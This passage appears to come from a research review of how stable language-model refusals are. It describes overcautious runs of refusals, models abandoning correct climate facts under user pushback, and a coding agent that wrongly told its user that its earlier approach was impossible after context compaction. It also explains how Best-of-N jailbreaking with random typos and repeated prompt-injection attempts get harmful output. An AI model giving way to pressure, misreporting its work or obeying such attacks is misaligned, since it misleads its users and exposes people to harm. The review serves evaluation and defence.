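Rewording can also change a model's answers to ordinary questions. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 34 models multiple-choice questions on subjects such as science and reading comprehension, each in six wordings and with no randomness in the choice of answer. On average, 15–30% of the questions got more than one answer. A refusal that changes with the phrasing might therefore reflect a general weakness in handling language. Among larger models, the more accurate ones were also more consistent. The relation was reversed among small models, because some of the weakest gave the same wrong answer to every wording.

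Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, separated this general weakness from a reaction to particular words. They took harmless prompts that models tended to refuse and identified the word in each that seemed to contribute most to the refusal. They then replaced it with a synonym not associated with harm, and had eight open models answer each version ten times. The refusal rate fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. When they instead replaced a word that had little to do with the refusal, the rate changed by at most 2 points, which was within the margin of error.

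The control rules out chance and a general sensitivity to rewording, since either would have shown up when the neutral word changed. Some caution is still needed because the researchers picked the most influential word, and an ordinary rewording would usually have less effect. Language models rather than people checked that the synonyms kept the meaning, and the largest model tested had 27 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues also set aside phrases such as "without getting caught", because deleting them changes the request.

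In another test, the researchers added an unrelated and highly alarming word to the end of 20 harmless prompts that Qwen 3.5 4B almost never refused. Refusals rose by 37 points more than with a neutral word. In nearly 99% of these refusals, the model treated the extra word as part of what the user wanted, so it may have misread the request and refused what it took the request to be, rather than refusing by reflex. Words suggesting an educational or professional purpose didn't lower the same model's refusals, though the researchers had expected them to.

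Resampling could not have revealed any of this. If the facts stay the same and changing one word changes the answer, the refusal depended at least partly on a surface cue. An average drop of 28 points doesn't show how much it depended on the cue, because the drop could arise in two ways. The model might have gone from always refusing to always helping on about a quarter of the prompts, which would mean that the word determined the answer in those cases. Or it might have become somewhat less likely to refuse every prompt, which could happen even if its refusals depend mainly on the right considerations and tone slightly affects close cases. Rewording experiments need repeated samples of each version to tell these apart.

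Rewording can also show that a model is reacting to what a prompt says rather than how it is phrased. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports that small models refused more often when a prompt opened with a claim of legal authority, such as a lawyer's or a supreme court's. To check whether the phrasing was responsible, the researchers reworded the claims, keeping their length and style, and tried them on 200 prompts from the category that models refused most. Llama refused 11 prompts under one wording of the lawyer's claim and 12 under the other, while refusals by Apertus, another small model, rose from 34 to 57. Under every rewording tested, refusals stayed well above their level without any claim, so the models were responding to the claim itself, and the phrasing affected only how strongly they responded.

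## What earlier turns add and a reset removes

Rewording experiments usually put each version of a request in a new conversation. In ordinary use, a request may come after an hour of other messages, and a reset removes those along with the refusal. The effect of the reset depends on whether those messages caused the refusal, contain a decision the model still needs, or include repeated insistence from the user that made the model more likely to comply.

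### A run of refusals that came from the conversation

In *A Cross-Model Study of Over-Compliance in Large Language Models*, Gupta tested how four models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic handle 400 underspecified, ambiguous, contradictory or nonsensical prompts. A sensible reply would ask for clarification or decline. Each model received every prompt under two sets of standing instructions, and a rule-based program sorted the 3,200 replies into nine categories. The models just answered between 58.0% and 98.8% of the time.

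Claude Haiku 4.5 received the ambiguous prompts one after another in the same thread and responded with a run of refusals that no other model produced. It ended the exchange instead of asking what the user meant, which made it look unusually wary of ambiguity compared with the other three models. When Gupta repeated the test three times with each prompt in its own session, the models still answered too readily, but Haiku's run of refusals was gone. Gupta concluded that the threading had caused the refusals and that they were not a stable property of the model.

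One likely explanation is that each refusal stayed in the transcript and made the next one more probable, as a compliant opening makes further compliance more probable in Marks and colleagues' account. But a long series of broken requests might also be a reason for suspicion. Comparing threaded with separate sessions can't distinguish between these explanations.

If the earlier prompts were irrelevant, the argument from reversal is right that Haiku's refusals didn't come from a stable value, because they disappeared when only irrelevant text was removed. But that conclusion applies to the refusals in the long thread, and the replies in the fresh sessions are better evidence of how the model treats ambiguity.

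### Decisions lost in compaction

Other resets remove something the model needed. *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) examines a coding session in which compaction did this. The user wanted to know why text copied from a terminal window arrived with stray line breaks and spaces, and asked the agent to fix one case of it. The agent, running the open model Qwen 3.8 27B, found and chose a way to do exactly what the user had asked, but its context filled up before it had built anything. After the compaction, it built a workaround instead and wrongly told the user that the approach it had chosen earlier was impossible.

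Woolford and Suzuki saved the session just before the compaction and ran it forward 15 times without compacting it. The agent stuck to its decision every time. Chance could still reverse the decision in up to 18% of such runs, at the 95% confidence level, but it is unlikely to be the main cause of the reversal. They then ran three methods of compaction from the same point, 35 times each. In one, the model writes a summary. The other two shorten the record by fixed rules, and one of these, which Woolford and Suzuki designed, keeps every user message and all of the agent's visible prose. With their method, the agent kept its direction about twice as often as with either alternative. It also did best with a second model, GPT-6.1 Terra.

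Woolford and Suzuki picked this session because compaction had gone wrong in it, so the experiment can't show how often that happens, but it is more informative about the cause. The agent had stated its decision only in its step-by-step reasoning, which the program that wrote the summaries never received. Their method still beat the others without access to that reasoning, so the agent's prose and actions must have contained some trace of the decision. In an exploratory reading of the transcripts, agents mostly kept their direction when they recognised their earlier intention, but often lost it when they had to work out that intention again from the code. Woolford and Suzuki call this loss of direction "reconsideration without new reason".

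An agent that has declined to do something could lose that decision in the same way, especially if its reasons appeared only in its chain of thought. Other research that Woolford and Suzuki review suggests that refusals are particularly likely to be lost, because compaction drops instructions about what not to do far more often than descriptions of what to build. Summaries also sometimes contain approvals that nobody gave, and agents have taken unauthorised actions as a result. Suppose an agent has refused to delete a customer database without permission, and the summary wrongly records that the user gave it. If the agent then deletes the database, it has acted on false information and may be just as unwilling as before to act without permission.

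### Climate facts under pressure

Earlier turns can also push a model away from an answer it would otherwise give. The model that objected to a date in a user's essay might accept the date after the user insists on it twice, then object again in a new conversation.

At the COP31 climate conference in November 2026, UNESCO and University College London reported a large test of whether models keep correct answers when users dispute them. The researchers disputed climate answers that 15 models had got right, as Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026) describes. They began with simple disagreement, then claimed expertise, and then fabricated evidence. Every model gave way on some answers, and some ended up endorsing falsehoods, such as that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. Accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure, according to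 Das's *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (2026).

EconoTimes' *UNESCO Study Finds AI Models Near Chance on Combined Climate Policies* (2026) reports that when a model eventually changed its answer, it did so at the first objection about eight times in ten. If the fall in accuracy reflects those changes, the first objection overturned roughly 25 to 28 answers in every 100, and the claims of expertise and the invented evidence together overturned only 6 or 7 more.

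Some of the answers seem to have been so weakly held that any objection would reverse them, while most of the rest withstood even fabricated evidence. The pattern would be odd if pressure simply accumulated. Even if all three kinds of challenge had been equally effective, only about four in ten of the reversals would have come at the first one.

Some of the weak refusals might have changed even if the user had not objected, since repeated answers vary by chance. A control turn with no objection would help to measure this. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) includes such turns, in which the user asks the model to continue but offers no evidence, authority, correction or claim.

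The 15 models may also have differed a lot from one another. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) notes that the UNESCO report names only two of them and gives no results by model. Illingworth so tested three false climate claims on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, using the same kinds of pressure in 27 conversations. The models didn't change their answer at the first objection in any conversation, although they would have in about seven at the average rate in UNESCO's test. Claude and Gemini opened every reply by repeating that the claim was false. The free version of ChatGPT stopped calling the claim false in five of its nine conversations, four times after the user claimed to be a climate scientist. Three claims are too few to rank the products, but the results suggest that "AI models give way" is too broad.

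Expressing doubt about the science may also affect a model differently from disputing its answer. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports that three open models did not shift towards false balance when users expressed scepticism about settled science. If anything, they shifted the other way.

Researchers at the University of Arizona studied seven older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, in longer conversations. University of Arizona News' *Study* reports that all seven were more susceptible to misinformation on obscure topics. The borderline explanation predicts this, because a model has less to support its first answer when its training text hardly covered the subject. Some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement within one conversation, which the researchers call "reverberation". The last answer from such a model is a poor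 guide to what it would usually say.

### Philosophical arguments against having a position

Pressure can also come from an argument that is hard to dismiss. *Beyond Social Pressure* (Au and Noronha, 2026) uses 90 questions in which a user cites philosophers to attack the idea that the model can have knowledge, values or a lasting identity. The model first states its position without pressure, then responds to the challenge. A judge model compares the two replies and scores the second as holding the position, partly giving way or fully giving way. All the models ran at temperature 0.

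On this measure, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super conceded least often (23.3%) and Ministral 8B most often (86.7%). But these rates include partial concessions, and no model conceded fully on more than 12.2% of the questions. Nemotron conceded fully slightly more often than Qwen 3 32B (10.0% against 6.7%, or nine questions against six), although Qwen's overall rate was three times as high.

Partial concessions are also hard to assess. In 22% of 152 cases, the judge and a human annotator disagreed about whether the model had given way, and two humans disagreed in 30% of a smaller set. Some of the concessions may have been reasonable. In one item, the model has agreed that its commitment to avoiding harm is a stable value that applies however a request is framed. The user then cites Daniel Dennett's theory of consciousness to argue that this commitment is only a story constructed after the fact, with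 no single decision-maker behind it. Many philosophers would concede something to that argument and still avoid harm. A model might do the same, and its refusals could remain just as reliable.

Au and Noronha then gave four of the models a second argument and asked whether they would revise their position in light of both. They added 180 paraphrases of the original questions to make the results less dependent on wording. Across 270 comparisons per model, the models moved back towards their original position in 50.9% of cases for Mistral Small, 47.0% for Llama 3.3 70B, 33.7% for Qwen and 11.8% for Nemotron.

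They conclude that Nemotron recovers worst, but it had given way on less than a quarter of the questions, so it had little to recover from. Nemotron and Qwen both recovered on roughly half of the questions they had given way on. More worryingly, Nemotron's position moved further from the original in 31.6% of cases, compared with 5.3% for Mistral Small, so a model that held out against one argument could still give way after a second.

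### Telling capitulation from its look-alikes

A model can appear to give in when it has kept its position. DeepSeek ranked as the most persuadable of the seven models in the Arizona study, mostly because it tended to give sarcastic answers, which the researchers could not interpret reliably.

Politeness causes similar trouble. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) has its judge look only at the model's last response. A reply passes if it acknowledges the user's view without agreeing or asks for the user's source without endorsing the claim. It fails if it softens a correct answer or offers a balanced account that leaves the false claim plausible. Under that rule, some of Illingworth's ChatGPT conversations might well fail even if the model never said the false claim was true.

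*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) records separately who the reply treats as the authority, whether it apologises or resists, and what evidence it offers, so an apology followed by the same answer can be counted as holding firm rather than giving in. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports that models that correct a user's false statement often mix the correction with affirmation, so the user may not notice it. A careful judge would then make the opposite mistake and credit the model with a disagreement that the user missed.

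*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, by Saad Aamir and Muhammad Awais Bin Adil, shows how much these distinctions can matter. Eight small models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, answered trivia questions and then faced one of four kinds of pushback: plain disagreement, an appeal to an authority, an expression of distress, or a report of what other people thought. The paper counts a flip when a model replaces a correct answer with a wrong one, and an abandonment when it no longer gives a clear answer.

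At least half of each model's apparent abandonments were objections to the challenge's premise, like the replies about having no friends, and don't show that the model had given up its answer. Plain disagreement flipped Qwen 2.5 1.5B's answers more often than distress did, but counting abandonments as well as flips made distress appear more effective, though this second difference could have been chance.

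Small numerical differences in a model's calculations could also be mistaken for an effect of earlier turns. Running the same model at lower numerical precision changed the label of about one reply in ten, which is more than many of the differences such studies report.

### When an objection should change the answer

Even a genuine change of answer may not be a fault. An objection carries information if users object to wrong answers more often than to right ones. Suppose they dispute 60% of a model's wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Each objection should then divide the odds that the model is right by six:

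odds after = odds before × (0.1 / 0.6)

If the model was 90% likely to be right before the objection, its odds fall from 9:1 to 1.5:1. It is still 60% likely to be right, so it should sound less sure but keep its answer. If it was only 70% likely to be right, the probability falls to 28%, and it should probably change its answer. If it was 99.99% likely to be right, as it might be about carbon dioxide and the climate, one objection should make almost no difference.

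A second objection that adds nothing new should count for much less than the first, because a user who has already disagreed would probably insist whether the model was right or wrong. A reasonable model would therefore give in to plain insistence mostly at the first objection, and more often on obscure questions than on familiar ones. The climate and Arizona studies found both patterns, but a reasonable model would not give up textbook climate science so often. It should also respond more to good evidence than to bare disagreement, although users can invent evidence as easily as they can invent a profession.

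A test that challenges only correct answers can't distinguish good judgement from stubbornness, since a model that never changes its answers would get a perfect score. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests both corrective and misleading persuasion, on knowledge and safety questions. A model can be good at accepting corrections partly because it accepts nearly everything. In the Arizona study, GPT-4o corrected its own errors every time it got a second chance, but Tan and colleagues report that its accuracy on a hard knowledge test was only 27.32% under sustained misleading persuasion.

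Aamir and Bin Adil also measured both effects. The table gives the percentage of initially correct answers that pushback turned wrong and the percentage of initially wrong answers that it turned right.

| Model | Correct answers lost (%) | Wrong answers repaired (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 17.9 | 3.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.0 | 7.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 23.7 | 13.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 18.3 | 19.4 |
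| Qwen 2.5 14B | 15.1 | 22.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34.6 | 9.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.2 | 17.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.9 | 33.3 |

They had predicted that pushback would do more harm than good at every size, but the two rates were about equal by 7 or 8 billion parameters. They conclude that asking a model of that size to double-check itself is roughly neutral. But the effect on accuracy depends on how often the model is right to begin with. At Qwen 2.5 14B's rates, disputing every answer would lower accuracy if it started above about 60%.

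The repair rates may also be too high. A question entered the test only if an automatic check had found the model's answer correct, so the "wrong" answers were ones that a judge model later rejected. One researcher re-read 80 replies that the judge had marked wrong and found that 14 were correct. Some of the repairs may have been correct answers that the judge rejected the first time and accepted the second.

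The effect of a user's insistence is easier to separate from the effect of evidence when the evidence is already in the context. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) gave 19 models climate claims and fixed evidence, then had users dispute the evidence. The disputes exposed failures that did not appear in the same kind of test without them.

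### A direction for giving way

Aamir and Bin Adil also looked for a sign of capitulation inside the models. As a network processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, and a "direction" is a pattern in that list that can be stronger or weaker. The researchers took questions on which a model had given in to one kind of pushback but not another, and calculated the average difference between the lists in the two cases. They then tested whether this direction could be used to predict when a model would give in on questions they had left out. A score of 0.5 would be no better than guessing and 1 would be perfect, and they decided in advance that a useful direction had to score at least 0.70.

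No model below 7 billion parameters reached the test's threshold. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.778, Qwen 2.5 14B 0.720 and Llama 3.1 8B 0.710. Removing the direction from Qwen 2.5 7B as it ran reduced its flip rate on new questions from 17.8% to 13.0% (95% interval for the reduction, 1.2 to 8.3 percentage points). Abandonments didn't rise, so the model was keeping its answers instead of avoiding the question. The same procedure had no detectable effect on Llama 3.1 8B, or on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, whose direction had failed the test.

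In one model, about a quarter of the capitulation depended on a direction that researchers could remove while leaving the correct answer in place. In those cases, the model still had what it needed to give its first answer, but the pushback interfered. The other three quarters are unexplained. The direction may also partly reflect the wording of the pushback, because each case where the model changed its answer was compared with one where it kept its answer under a different kind of challenge. A later check suggested that wording was not the main factor.

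### Which answer is the model's own

When the user has only insisted, the answer in a fresh conversation seems to better reflect the model's real view, because insistence is an irrelevant detail and a reset removes the distortion it caused. But a model's first answer can also be hasty or ignorant. If the user has pointed out a real mistake, the reset restores it, so the later answer better reflects the model's real view.

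An experimenter could separate the effect of the argument from that of the complaints by moving the argument to a new conversation without the quarrel. If the user's case for the date in the essay persuades a model that hasn't yet taken a side, the argument probably changed the model's answer. If it persuades the model only after three rounds of complaint, the change probably came from the complaints. The same test would suit cases where a model stops refusing late in a conversation, as may have happened in the GAO tests.

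### Agreement across contexts

Another approach is to ask which answers survive a change of surroundings. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, tested whether such answers are more likely to be correct. They put a sentence on the same topic in front of each question, worded so that it had no bearing on the answer. One arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace, for instance, followed a remark that many tourists had visited an ancient castle that weekend. They sampled 30 answers to the original question and 30 with added sentences, and measured how far apart the two sets were:

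C3 = 1 − D(answers to the original, answers with added context)

D is a distance from 0 to 1, and C3 stands for cross-contextual consistency. The score does not measure whether the answers are right.

The table shows how well C3 separated correct from incorrect answers, averaged over 16 models, and compares it with other signs of confidence. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

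| Task | C3 | Same prompt repeated | Paraphrased prompt | Model's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problems | 0.917 | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.532 |
| Long factual answers | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.496 |
| Programming | 0.847 | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.528 |
| Short factual answers | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.490 |
| Common sense | 0.722 | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.542 |
| School statistics | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.496 |

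C3 did best on every task, but it beat repeating the prompt by only 0.015 to 0.079. The models' stated confidence was almost useless. Ten more models also answered the statistics questions. On these questions, newer models tended to have higher C3 scores, but the score was only slightly better than chance at identifying their correct answers.

Paraphrasing did worse than plain repetition on all six tasks. Wu and colleagues note that a paraphrase can change the meaning of a question, which was also the main weakness of the rewording experiments. Adding a neutral sentence leaves the question intact. However, the score compares two sets of answers and ignores how varied each set is, so a model that guessed at random with and without the extra sentence would score close to 1.

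Refusals have no answer key, and none of the six tasks was about refusing, so the link with correctness may not hold for refusals. An evaluator could still easily apply the procedure by putting unrelated sentences or turns before a request and comparing how often the model refuses with and without them. That comparison would have exposed Haiku's run of refusals but would miss a mistaken refusal that the model repeats in every context.

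## Thousands of attempts: the best-of-n experiments

Putting unrelated text before a request shows how often a model refuses on average. But someone who wants a harmful answer needs only one success, and can keep changing irrelevant details until a version gets through. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) automated this in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, trying up to 10,000 versions of each request. They were testing security, but their follow-up experiments on why the attempts succeeded are also direct evidence of how stable the refusals were.

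### Up to 10,000 attempts per request

The researchers took 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, leaving out those for copyrighted text (the topic on which Larsen's small models were least stable). The program made random typographical changes that kept a request readable, then sent it to a model at temperature 1. If GPT-4o judged the reply harmful, the program moved on to the next request. Otherwise it tried again with new random changes. Every version asked for the same thing, and the model had no record of the earlier attempts.

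The researchers then read every reply that GPT-4o had flagged. They counted a partial answer as a success if it contained relevant information, though they report that most successes were comprehensive.

When asked once in plain words, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to one of the 159 requests (0.6%). With up to 10,000 varied attempts, the share rose to 78%. It reached 89% for GPT-4o and 50% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had given no harmful answers to the plain requests. A hundred attempts were enough to get harmful answers to 41% of the requests to Claude and 50% of those to GPT-4o, where they cost $9.

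The method also worked when the program varied the look of a picture containing the request, or the sound of a voice reading it aloud, instead of the spelling of typed text. After 7,200 attempts, it had succeeded on 56% of the requests to GPT-4o with pictures and 87% with typed text.

In all these percentages, a request counts as a failure if the model complied even once. The forgetful archive guard, who admits one visitor in 10,000, would have a 63% chance of failing such a test over 10,000 attempts. To interpret these failures, we need to know what the attempts that succeeded in getting an answer had in common.

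### Repeating and varying

Each attempt changed both the text of the request and the random draw. To separate the two effects, Hughes and colleagues also sent each unaltered request 500 times at temperature 1. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, 500 varied attempts succeeded on 24% of the requests, 3.5 times as many as repetition. For the other two models, varied attempts succeeded on 56% of the requests, 22 times as many as repetition, and on 68%, 3.5 times as many.

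The paper attributes the 56% to GPT-4o and the 68% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These figures appear to be swapped, because attacks succeeded more often on GPT-4o than on Claude after both 100 and 10,000 attempts. Either way, repetition alone succeeded on about 7% of the requests for Gemini, 3% for one of the other two models and 19% for the other. Random sampling therefore overcame some refusals, but most of the successes required changes to the text.

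The opposite test keeps the changes to the text but removes the randomness in sampling by setting the temperature to 0. This lowered the success rate after 10,000 varied attempts by only 0.7 points for Claude 3 Opus, and most of the models lost little. The largest drop was 27.7 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a large loss from a starting rate of 50%. Repeating the unaltered requests at temperature 0 barely raised the success rate over 500 tries.

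Refusals flipped rarely when the text stayed the same and often when only the wording changed, as we would expect if they depended on a surface cue. But Hughes and colleagues couldn't find one. They gave the models lists of variants that had succeeded and variants that had failed, and asked them to describe each list. The models identified no difference, and the researchers found no significant relation between the kind of change and the subject of the request. A classifier trained on the two lists would have been a better test, because a language model could easily miss a statistical pattern in long lists of garbled text. Still, the result differs from that of Zhang and colleagues, who found that replacing one alarming word reduced refusals, as one would predict.

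### Variants that had worked once

If a variant succeeds because of something in its text, it should succeed again. Hughes and colleagues took the typed variants that had obtained a harmful answer and resent each one 100 times. The table gives the percentage of these attempts that succeeded.

| Model | Temperature 1 (%) | Temperature 0 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.0 | 51.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.7 | 50.3 |
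| GPT-4o mini | 26.4 | 28.7 |
| GPT-4o | 24.3 | 27.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15.5 | 23.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.9 | 15.0 |

For temperature 1, the paper gives an average of about 20% in the introduction, 30% in the main text and 32% beside the table. The six figures above average 29%. The 20% figure may include pictures and recordings, for which redraws succeeded 25% and 15% of the time. For temperature 0, the paper gives an average of 47%, but the figures in the table average 33%. The ranges for individual models are safer to rely on than these averages.

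Hughes and colleagues conclude that the method exploits randomness in the system and doesn't discover reliable ways past a refusal. They are right that a successful variant can't be reused reliably, but they understate the effect of how a request was typed. If a request has an even chance of succeeding within 100 attempts, its average variant works about 0.7% of the time, since 1 − 0.993^100 ≈ 0.5. If all variants were equally good, one that had worked once would work again 0.7% of the time, but for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, such variants worked again 46% of the time. Easier requests raise that average, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. A small share of the variants must have made the model far more likely to comply than the rest did.

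Resampling at temperature 0 supports this, since individual variants either succeeded nearly every time or failed nearly every time. So for about half of Claude's successful variants, the changes in typing had turned the model's default reply into a harmful answer. The other half had also needed a favorable random sample.

### How noise can overcome a large lead

Typing errors can have this effect even if they don't favour compliance on average. The model of close choices in "What a stable value would predict" shows how. Suppose refusing leads helping by 6, and chance in the sampling gives each option a spread of 1, as before. The model then complies with the plain request about once in 90,000 tries. Now suppose that each random change in the typing also moves the lead, up as often as down, with a spread of 2. The probability that an attempt succeeds becomes

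P = Φ( −6 / √(1² + 1² + 2²) ) ≈ 0.007

or about one attempt in 140. Five hundred repeats of the plain request would have a 0.6% chance of producing a success, and 500 varied attempts would have a 97% chance. A variant that had worked once would work again about 22% of the time, because the successes come mostly from variants that happened to shrink the lead. If we remove the chance in the sampling, about one varied attempt in 740 still succeeds.

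The numbers are invented, but they reproduce most of the experiments' findings without any cue that a person could pick out. They also suggest that a single plain request is a poor test because the model appears to always refuse whether the lead is 6 or 60.

### Should typing errors move a value?

On one reading, these results suggest that the models did not have a stable value. The condition for a stable value was that changing irrelevant details should leave the probability of refusing about the same. Typing errors are clearly irrelevant, yet some variants lowered that probability from nearly 100% to about 50%.

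We can't excuse this as a response to new information, as we could with the owner of the filing cabinet. Odd typing in a request for weapons suggests, if anything, that the sender may be trying to get past a filter. A model that took into account who was likely to be asking should have become more likely to refuse.

The models understood the garbled requests well enough to answer them, often comprehensively, but they may have recognised the harm too late. Having begun the reply in a helpful tone, they may then have carried on in the same way, as Marks and colleagues' account of compliant openings would predict. A failure of recognition is a better excuse, because it doesn't show that a model lacks the value behind its refusals. The experiment doesn't test whether the failure was one of perception or of momentum, and either would be worrying, since a value that depends on neat typing offers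 little protection.

The other reading is based on which requests were hard. Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by how many attempts each needed, with those that never succeeded tied for last, and compared the rankings across models. A rank correlation is 1 if two models have the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. For most pairs of models, it was between 0.6 and 0.8. The number of attempts a given request needed varied much more between models than its rank did.

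Something about the request itself seems to set how much random noise a refusal can withstand. If refusals depended only on how a request happened to be typed, different companies' models would have no reason to agree on which requests were hard. In the example above, a request for which refusing led by 8 would need around 1,800 attempts on average, compared with 140 for a lead of 6. The model refuses both nearly every time when they are asked plainly, so adding noise can reveal a difference that plain requests hide.

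It is less clear what that something is. It could be the severity of the harm, or the presence of alarming words, since "bomb" is still recognisable with a letter out of place. The order may also reflect the models' abilities, because a model that doesn't know how to do what the user wants will need many attempts to produce a harmful answer even if it hardly ever refuses. And companies may train their models on similar examples of what to refuse.

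Models can also agree about difficulty when the difficulty comes from their mistakes. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* analyses the replies of 81 models to the 450 XSTest prompts, many of which only sound dangerous. It gives each prompt one number for difficulty and each model one number for skill, and uses the difference to predict whether the model will respond correctly:

p = σ(θ − z)

Here θ is the model's skill, z is the prompt's difficulty, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. On replies held back from the fitting, the predictions scored 0.90, where guessing would score 0.5. Part of that score comes from some models being better than others. But the score also suggests that, in this kind of test, different models commonly find the same prompts hard, and some of that agreement may come from harmless prompts that many models misjudge.

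The researchers included a version of Llama 3 trained with circuit breaking, a defence that interferes with the model's internal processing when it starts to produce something harmful. Its order also correlated less with those of the other models, at only 0.3 to 0.5. If severity alone set the order, the type of defence should have mattered less.

The two readings are compatible, and the evidence partly supports both. The models' refusals responded to something in the request beyond its spelling, so they didn't come from surface cues alone. But irrelevant changes could disturb them far too much for them to count as coming from a stable value by the strict definition. To find out whether the models were weighing harm, an experimenter could have people rate the severity of all 159 requests, and use versions of the models without refusal training to check which requests the models were able to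 answer.

### Refusals by the model and blocks by the service

All the models in these experiments are now out of date. When Hughes, Price and colleagues (2025) presented the work at NeurIPS, they added that it also succeeded against reasoning models such as o1, which has since been replaced too. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*, which covers 81 models, marks the collection of plain requests as saturated, meaning that it no longer distinguishes leading models. Plain requests from other collections still succeed occasionally. In April 2026, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) reported in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* that harmful requests had a 3.84% success rate before being rewritten in the styles of the humanities.

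Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future*, published on 1 December 2026, introduced a broader comparison called the Safety Index. It combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether refusals hold under common techniques for getting past them. The score averages how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones of the same type, with more weight on the refusals, so a model can't get a top score by refusing everything.

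The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It leaves out areas such as bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgement. This makes the scores easier to defend but removes many of the borderline cases where Larsen and others found refusals least stable.

Artificial Analysis also separates refusals by the model from blocks by the service around it. This matters because the index tests closed models through their developers' own services but runs open models locally without safety filters. That is a reasonable way to measure what a motivated person would face. But if a closed model does better than an open one, the difference could come from the filter, even if both models are disposed to refuse the same requests.

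SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers tests conducted before the model's release in November 2026, in which the biosecurity organisation sent it requests about evading screening. An early variant with the service's biological classifiers switched off rarely refused, while variants with the full production safeguards refused every time. Anyone testing only the finished product would have seen consistent refusals and might have wrongly concluded that the model itself reliably refused. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request even without the classifiers.

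Anthropic offers the same model under two names. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards for general release, while approved organisations can apply to use Mythos. Fable can therefore block a request that Mythos answers.

The previous version shows that the model's own refusals don't always improve with each release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It did better on claude.ai, where the standing instructions include safety guidance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 also reports a slight decline in performance on single harmful requests, mainly on questions about illegal substances.

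Such blocks have also affected published test results. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how, when Claude Fable 5's safeguards raised a flag, evaluators using the API received an outright refusal. In *RefusalBench*, refusal rates on identical biology prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across 19 models. The paper attributes the high rate for Anthropic's models more to how researchers accessed them than to the models' weights.

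### Repeated attempts on current models

The best current models resist individual attempts well. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single deliberate jailbreak will get help with chemical or biological weapons. Such attempts should be much stronger than random typing errors. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the chance is 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, also from November 2026, it is 5.7% and 6.2%. These figures measure safeguards, so a failed attempt doesn't necessarily mean the model itself refused.

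A low success rate for one attempt is compatible with very different success rates over a hundred. If every attempt on GPT-6.2 Astra had an independent 1.4% chance of success, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed 76% of the time. If instead 1.4% of the requests always succeeded and the rest never did, the success rate would still be 1.4% after a hundred attempts.

The results of a public contest suggest that some attempts are much more likely to succeed than others. Gray Swan counted 5.7 million messages from 4,508 people to 26 models, and 2.8% of the messages succeeded. Only 1,179 participants had any success, and they averaged about 133 successes each. Some of the others may have sent just a few messages, but this concentration is still easier to explain if some people had found reusable techniques, which were the more serious kind of failure for the archive guard.

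In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions, looking for jailbreaks that work reliably (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The researchers found hundreds for the two weakest models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and broke each model for under $300. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Other jailbreaks may exist that their toolkit couldn't produce, but the contrast shows that leading models are not all equally vulnerable to reliable jailbreaks.

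Prompt injection is a related problem in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads. The agent may not recognise that the instructions come from an attacker, so following them is different from abandoning a refusal. VentureBeat reports results for up to 200 attempts from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. When the agent operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, an attack had succeeded 78.6% of the time without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

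If each attempt through the graphical interface had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would have succeeded 98% of the time. After 200 attempts, more than a fifth of the attacks had still not worked.

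## What a success curve says about a refusal

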